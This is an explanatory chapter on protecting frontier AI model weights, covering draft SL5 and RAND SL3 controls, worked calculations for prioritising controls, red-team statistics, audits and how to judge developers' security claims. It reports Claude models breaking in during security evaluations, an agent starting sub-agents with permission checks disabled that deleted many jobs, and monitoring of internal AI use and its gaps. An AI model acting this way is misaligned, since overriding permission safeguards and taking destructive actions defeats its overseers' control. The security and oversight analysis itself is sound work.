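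An unofficial web copy of Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard lists 43 controls in ten families, compared with 262 for RAND's SL3. The draft is shorter, even though SL5 is far more demanding, because it leaves out most of what an organisation needs. Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 also requires most controls from existing high-security baselines, so a lab that installed only the 43 listed controls would fall far short of it. They plan to show in later revisions how those baselines, including the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, correspond to SL5.

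The first version concentrates on work that a lab has to plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing organisational capabilities. Some of this work has no equivalent in SP 800-53, so the draft also draws on ICD 705, the American government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The ICD 705 rules that apply depend on whether the lab is worried only about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage, stolen research and the models themselves. A lab therefore needs a threat model before it can apply even the strictest list.

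The draft is still changing. It appeared in March 2026 and the web copy lists 4 June as its latest update, but the SL5 Task Force (2026) still labels it version 0.1. A developer that says it follows version 0.1 should also give the date of the copy it used.

NIST has its own overlay project for AI, but it is at an earlier stage. The project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until 20 October 2026, when it was renamed after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

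By that date, the project page had a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, but no public draft of a complete overlay. The outline (NIST, 2026) covers predictive systems, which classify or forecast, for example by predicting whether a payment is fraudulent. The example lab needs the overlay for developers, for which NIST (2025) describes a mapping, "resources pending", from SP 800-53 to NIST's guidance on secure AI development and on the misuse of models. The lab therefore uses RAND's SL3 controls as its minimum and will compare them with NIST's developer overlay if NIST publishes one.

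### Which control to buy next

RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong on each list than about which ones contribute most to security, so a lab that adopts a list still has to decide what to implement first.

The example lab's team compares three controls. To keep the comparison simple, it starts again from the lab without any controls, where an operation that tries all three paths has a 0.575 chance of success. The effects are illustrative, like all the lab's numbers:

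| Control | Effect | Chance left if the lab buys only this |
|---|---|---|
| X: a second person approves every large export from the weight systems | Cuts path A by 60% and path B by 80% | 0.297 |
| Y: the training cluster runs only allow-listed code | Cuts path C by 80% | 0.515 |
| Z: hardware keys for logging in | Cuts path A by 80% | 0.419 |

X is less effective on path A than on path B because an intruder who has spent months expanding their access may also have taken over the approver's account. The 80% for Y includes the effect of outbound isolation, which the team scored together with allow-listing. Isolation would probably also hinder exports on the other two paths, but the comparison doesn't include that effect.

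X is clearly the best first purchase. It lowers path A from 0.315 to 0.126 and path B from 0.27 to 0.054, and leaves path C at 0.15:

1 − (1 − 0.126) × (1 − 0.054) × (1 − 0.15) = 1 − 0.874 × 0.946 × 0.85 = 0.297

A manager looking at the table would probably buy Z next, since it has the second-lowest figure. But the table describes a lab that has bought nothing yet. Once X is in place, the order changes:

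| Second purchase | Chance left after X and this | Reduction after X | Reduction if bought alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.198 | 0.099 | 0.060 |
| Z | 0.216 | 0.081 | 0.156 |

Z loses about half its value because it protects path A, where X has already stopped most attacks. Y gains value because it blocks path C, which saves the weights only if the attackers would have failed on paths A and B. That is true of 50% of operations before X is in place and 83% afterwards.

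The second-place ranking could change, because the two controls would be about equally good if Y stopped 65% of attacks on path C instead of 80%. The calculation also assumes that X and Z fail independently, though both may rely on the lab's identity system.

RAND's 2024 lists would lead to a different choice. They introduce hardware keys at SL2, approval by more than one person at SL3, and strict allow-listing only at SL4. A lab aiming for SL3 would adopt Z and X and could leave out Y. It would still have some protection on path C, because the SL3 list includes keeping a software inventory and using as little outside code as possible near the weights. The list may well be right for a typical developer, but the example lab's calculation depends on its own estimate for path C, which it can defend or revise.

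The team can try all eight combinations of three controls, but 262 controls have too many combinations to try, so it picks the best next control, recalculates every path and repeats. This usually gives a sensible order, but it can overlook controls that are worth little separately and a lot together. For example, logging and log review each score close to zero alone because neither is useful without the other.

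Large organisations often use rougher methods. *A Methodology for Quantifying the Value of Cybersecurity Investments in the Navy* (Wilson, Arena and colleagues, 2022) presents 12 scales for scoring proposed US Navy investments, grouped under impact and exploitability, and reports a test of the method on historical Navy data. Scales like these let managers compare very different proposals without modelling every attack path. But if the example lab scored its options this way, it would have to score Y and Z again after buying X.

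### Cost, lead time and lost research speed

The team adds three more columns. It assumes that the lab spends $500 million a year on research, so a control that slows all research by 1% costs $5 million a year.

| Control | Purchase and staff, first year | Lead time | Research lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: export approval | $0.4 million | 2 months | 0.1%, or $0.5 million |
| Y: allow-listed code | $3 million | 9 months | 4%, or $20 million |
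| Z: hardware keys | $0.1 million | 1 month | Almost none |

One group of engineers needs 12 months to install the controls one after another in any order, but the order affects how exposed the lab is in the meantime. Suppose an attack is equally likely in any month. If the engineers install the controls with the largest reductions first (X, then Y, then Z), the attack's average chance of success over the year is 0.335. If they start with the quick controls (Z, then X, then Y), it is 0.280. Z is a good first purchase because it takes only a month to install, even though it was the worse choice for the second.

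If a second group starts on Y on the first day while the first group installs Z and X, the average falls to 0.252. The SL5 draft emphasises slow work for this reason, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise advise organisations whose know-how may need the highest levels to plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks.

Lost research time is the largest cost in the table and the easiest to leave out, because no supplier bills for it. Y costs $3 million to buy and run but $23 million in all. With X and Z already in place, Y would lower the chance that an operation succeeds from 0.216 to 0.106. If the lab again assumes a 20% chance of an attempt each year, Y has about a 2.2% chance of preventing a theft each year. It is worth its cost only if a theft would do more than about $1 billion of damage ($23 million ÷ 0.022).

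The lab might well put its own loss below $1 billion, because it would still have the model even if it lost customers and part of its lead. The loss to everyone else could be far higher if the thieves used the model to make a biological weapon. The lab would therefore reject Y if it counted only its own losses, but would probably buy it if it counted all the damage. RAND's argument for shared lists is strongest here, because better estimates of the attack paths wouldn't settle whose losses to count.

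This dispute is sharper at higher security levels. RAND writes that SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that required the largest compromises. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unjustified. They also disagreed about caps on outgoing data, which some considered an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate work and others considered ineffective and harmful. RAND thinks better interfaces to the weights could ease the disagreement over access, because researchers who can work without direct access lose less when the lab removes it.

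Meeting SL5 can prevent a lab from using its model for its intended purpose. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings that would run trained models at SL5, with strictly separated parts and hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. RAND says developers could build them today with proven technology. But the buildings would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The example lab updates its serving software every week and sells to the public, so it could protect a reserve copy of its model this way, but not the service that earns its revenue.

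For now, the lab orders the hardware keys, starts on export approval and gives allow-listing to a second group of engineers. It then works through the rest of RAND's 262 controls, using its threat model to guide the order. If it leaves one out, it records the reason, the paths affected and the director who accepted the risk.

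## Testing the scores and judging a developer's claims

The example lab's hardware keys are now in use, and the team has scored them 0.8 against outsiders. Like most of its scores, this one is still a guess. The team can check its scores in four ways:

| Method | What people do | What it can show about a score | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration check | Compare a system's settings with the intended ones | Coverage and the share of time a control works | Ways around a control that is set up correctly |
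| Penetration test | Try to break into one part of the system | Strength against that kind of attack | Ways in through other parts |
| Red-team exercise | Pursue an attacker's goal by any route the rules allow, often without warning the defenders | How whole paths, alarms and responses hold up, and which controls fail together | Attacks the testers can't or may not try |
| Incident review | Reconstruct a real failure from the records | How controls performed outside a test | Incidents that nobody noticed |

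A program can check every hour whether each network exit enforces the transfer limit. If the lab had used one last year, it would have known within an hour that engineers had switched the device off, and the gap would probably not have lasted 25 days. But the program would report a flawed device as correctly installed. A penetration tester might find the flaw, but a tester whose contract covers only the device won't discover that the night shift lifts the limit for anyone who phones with a convincing emergency. A red team could discover this by phoning the night shift with an invented emergency.

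Incident reviews depend on somebody noticing the incident. Rep. Casar's office notes in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three break-ins by Claude models during security evaluations happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic had the records, but nobody had recognised what was in them when it began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

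Sometimes there are no records either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, describes a case in which Anthropic did not log an employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, but nothing would have been missing if the agent had copied a checkpoint instead.

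RAND's SL3 list includes two ways to look for unnoticed incidents. Compromise assessments search for intruders already inside, and honeypots are decoys that no honest user has a reason to touch. The example lab keeps a dummy checkpoint in its store, and reading it triggers an alarm.

### What RAND requires of a red team

At SL2, RAND requires outside reviews and a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. SL3 adds ongoing penetration tests, including tests of physical entry, and "advanced red-teaming" with six features:

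- an elite external team
- substantial funding
- access to the system's design and code
- tests of insider threats
- expanded access
- attention to the weights and to authentication

These features bring the testers closer to matching the attacker. An OC3 operation has ten experienced professionals for several months. If the example lab hires four testers for six weeks, it gets 24 person-weeks of work, while ten attackers working for half a year have 260. The lab partly makes up the difference by giving its testers the design documents and source code, which an attacker might need months to work out.

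Expanded access saves time too. Testers who spend five of their six weeks failing to steal a password learn little about the controls behind the login. The lab therefore gives testers a training engineer's account at the start of some exercises. This also produces the conditional figures that the lab needs for the later controls in its formula.

At SL4, RAND adds experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, and both automated and manual attempts to extract the weights.

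A reader should check what a red team attacked. Anthropic recorded a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming" as completed on 6 October 2026. The goal was about safeguards against misuse of the company's models, so completing it is not evidence that the weights are secure.

### What 20 failed attacks prove

Suppose the testers try 20 times to get a dummy checkpoint past the transfer limit and fail every time. Their success rate is 0%, but an attacker's could be higher. Even if one attack in ten got through on average, 20 attempts would all fail 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). To find how high the true rate *p* could plausibly be, the team looks for the rate at which 20 failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

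(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The lab can therefore state with 95% confidence that the success rate is no more than 13.9%, which means the device stops at least 86% of such attacks where it is present and working. The confidence level is 95% because, if the true success rate were higher than 13.9%, there would be less than a 5% chance of all 20 attempts failing.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Lowest plausible strength |
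|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 0.86 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.99 |

Few labs will run 299 serious attempts against one control, so a claim of 0.99 needs other support, such as a proof that the hardware can't send data any faster. If even one of the 20 attempts succeeds, the upper limit rises from 13.9% to 21.6%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers had four ideas and tried each five times, they may have made only four independent attempts, which would raise the limit to 53%. The attempts also have to be comparable. Suppose the seventh succeeds, the lab repairs the flaw and the remaining 13 fail. Only those 13 tested the repaired device, so its limit is 21%.

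Selective publication can mislead readers as well. If 10% of attacks succeed, a developer that runs five exercises of 20 attempts each has a 48% chance of at least one exercise with no successful attacks. A reader who sees only that exercise will overestimate the control.

### When the testers are weaker than the attacker

Even with 20 independent attempts, the 13.9% applies only to attackers like the testers. Suppose the device has a flaw that the hired team can exploit in 5% of attempts and a criminal syndicate in 60%. The hired team then has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.95²⁰). If that happens, the lab would report a success rate of at most 13.9%, although the syndicate's is 60%. More attempts by the same team might not help, because if they lack the skill to find the flaw, they could fail 299 times and the syndicate would still succeed in 60% of its attempts.

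The example lab has reason to be suspicious of the 20 failures because it had estimated the device's strength at 0.6, which means that 40% of attempts should have succeeded. At that strength, the chance of all 20 attempts failing would be 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000. Either the device is much stronger than the team thought, or the testers are much less skilled than the attacker it had in mind. Before raising the score, the team hides ten flaws of varying difficulty in a copy of the system and counts how many the testers find.

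Good enough testers are hardest to find when the attacker is a state. Constantin (2026) reports one response in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Former intelligence officers could make a lab's exercises more realistic, but hiring them doesn't show that any particular control works.

### Reopening a score

The example lab next asks the testers to attack its identity system, which all three controls on path A rely on. They take it over in five weeks through an administrator's account that the lab should have closed. One success isn't enough to give a precise rate, but the team's 10% estimate for this common-cause failure now looks too low. The team raises it to 25%, the top of its range, which increases path A's chance of success from 4.0% to 8.6%.

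The lab closes the account the same day, but doesn't go straight back to 10%, because that estimate depended on no such account existing. The team looks for similar accounts, asks the testers to try again and settles on 15%, which gives path A a 5.5% chance. It also reopens the score for two-person approval on path B, which relies on the same system.

A change to the system can make a score wrong even if no test has failed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The example lab does the same with its scores. When an engineer opens a new network exit, the transfer limit's score drops to 0.2, the bottom of its range, until someone tests the new exit.

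Changes outside the lab are easier to miss. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives three reasons why the company expects weight security to get harder: it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, attackers' abilities are growing faster than defences, and thieves have more reason to steal weights as other ways to copy or misuse a model are closed off. Configuration checks would not detect any of these changes, so the example lab also gives every score an expiry date.

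### How secure the leading developers are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, attributed the claim to two people familiar with the matter but could not verify the report. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. The only named specialist to give a rating was Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices. She told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026). Newmoney's Greek summary of the report stresses that the rating estimates how well the companies could resist an attack and is not a finding that anyone has stolen a model.

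The rating is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Neither Reuters nor The Free Press Journal names the assessors or explains whether they tested the controls or just counted them. Whether they used RAND's 2024 list or the 262 controls of August 2026 is also unclear. "Just below SL3" could describe a company that lacks a few hardware rules or one that has no insider-threat programme. These weaknesses are very different because extra investment against one kind of attack, as RAND points out, doesn't make up for a gap in defences against another.

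Anthropic has published more about itself, including a 186-page risk report in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the company's decision to raise its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The report covers weight theft in an appendix, not as one of its four threat models.

The appendix to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders, and nation-states with new chains of zero-day flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers. Its admission about itself is credible because it is unflattering, but its claim about competitors is weaker evidence because Anthropic presumably can't inspect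 their systems. The stated scope is consistent with Rosen's view, because SL3 covers insiders as well as criminals.

The appendix lists ten controls, including hardware keys, two-person approval for access to weights, and limits on outgoing bandwidth. The example lab relies on these three on path A. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without revealing which. If the six were chosen at random, the chance that none of the three has a redacted caveat would be 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8, or one in 30.

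Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks mostly describe the security the companies require of themselves, not how well it works. OpenAI says it monitors Astra wherever the model works as an agent, but a reader would need test results to judge how much the monitoring catches.

An outside test of a working control at Anthropic is one example of such evidence. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its internal AI use. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also reports that the company's recent cyber incidents all occurred in a type of traffic that the monitor sampled at a rate of only 0.2%.

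| Evidence | Who made the judgement | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic | Its own controls and which attackers they should stop |
| Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks | The companies | The security they require of themselves |
| The Financial Times' rating | Unnamed assessors | Two companies' overall level |
| Rosen's statement | An outside specialist | Two companies' practices |
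| METR's test | An outsider with inside access | One working control, which monitors AI use rather than the weights |

### Scores for written policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

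Protection against weight theft falls under risk treatment, where the median was 21%. Stelling and colleagues want companies to set thresholds in pairs, so that when a measure of danger reaches a stated level, a measure of how well the safeguards work must also reach a stated level. The safeguard measure resembles the example lab's control scores, but a company can get credit for promising a threshold before anyone has measured the control. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a document may not reflect what a company does.

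A company that promises two-person approval but never installs it would score higher on this criterion than one that has used it for years and published nothing, although only the second has any protection. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that the company would stop 34% of attacks. Anthropic has also revised its policy since the study.

A safeguard can stop working while the policy stays the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to the platforms. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so that record could not reveal that the filters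 were off. These filters guard against misuse rather than theft, but a control on the weights could fail in the same way.

Written commitments still give outsiders something to enforce. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. Commitments worded this way are hard to break, so the fines could encourage vagueness. Some controls also cost much more than the fine for one violation, which would make breaking a commitment cheaper than keeping it. The example lab's allow-listing, for instance, costs $23 million a year.

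### Audits and enforcement

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with access to non-public information check developers' claims, including those about information security. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with auditors relying more on what the company tells them at the lower levels. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2, which involves more access and a view of the whole company, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. A clean AAL-1 audit therefore would not rule out that a developer had hidden its failed tests.

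They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor.

Outside reviewers with access sometimes disagree with the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* used non-public material to examine Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 risk report, that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It found that the section did not adequately support that conclusion. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

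An auditor can report a weakness but can't make a company fix it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American compliance regimes and compared four approaches for AI developers. Their ratings are judgements, not measurements:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
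| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

Brundage and colleagues focus on the quality of the auditors' evidence, while Mitch and colleagues give more attention to what happens when a developer fails. Under government enforcement, a developer could face penalties or have to suspend operations. Inspectors could also rely on whistleblowers and the government's own penetration tests.

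Those tests could be especially useful for weights. If the likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, testers from the developer's own government may come closest to matching its abilities, although the tests would also give the state a detailed list of the company's weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues also suggest wider voluntary access to government testing, so developers might get some of this help without a mandate. The Free Press Journal quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

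### How much to publish

A developer that publishes every weakness helps its attackers. For example, an intruder who knows which network exit lacks a cap will use it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company withheld specific gaps in its monitoring partly to keep them out of the training data of AI models, which might otherwise learn how to avoid the monitoring.

But redaction protects less than it seems to. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* states that all full-time employees can read the unredacted version. An insider therefore already has access to the details, and a foreign service needs to recruit only one employee to get them. Customers, legislators and researchers trying to judge the company's claims can't read them.

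An outside reader can partly solve this problem. Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text it had redacted from a pilot risk report and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. The public then has to trust METR, but no longer has to rely on the company alone.

Developers can also publish a lot without helping a thief. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections has sections on attackers, assets, attack vectors, security measures and audits. The example lab goes further and publishes test results. A statement such as "In June an outside team, starting with an engineer's account, made 20 attempts to export a dummy checkpoint, and all failed" gives a thief very little useful information. When a test defeats the lab's defences, the lab tells its auditors immediately but publishes the result only after it has repaired the flaw.

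### Questions for a published threat model

1. **Which copies of the weights does it cover?** Research checkpoints, backups and copies at cloud providers are easy to leave out.
2. **Which attackers does it exclude?** Look in the footnotes and definitions. A developer may claim to cover insiders but define the word narrowly.
3. **Does it explain how an attack would unfold?** A list of controls doesn't show whether any of them stands between a given attacker and the weights.
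4. **Where does each control apply, and how often does it work?** "We use two-person approval" could mean for every request or for one system on weekdays.
5. **Which single failure would defeat several controls?** If the developer can't name one, it probably hasn't looked.
6. **Who tested the controls?** Ask how skilled the testers were, what access they started with, how long they had and how many independent attempts they made.
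7. **Has the developer published every test or only the successful ones?**
8. **What has changed since the last test?** A new data centre, supplier or model may have made the result obsolete.
9. **Who outside the company has read the redacted parts?** Ask also who pays them and whether they can publish a disagreement.
10. **What result would make the developer delay a model?** If no test result could change its plans, the scores play no part in its decisions.
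11. **Whose losses did it count?** A control that costs too much for the company may be cheap for everyone else who would suffer from a theft.
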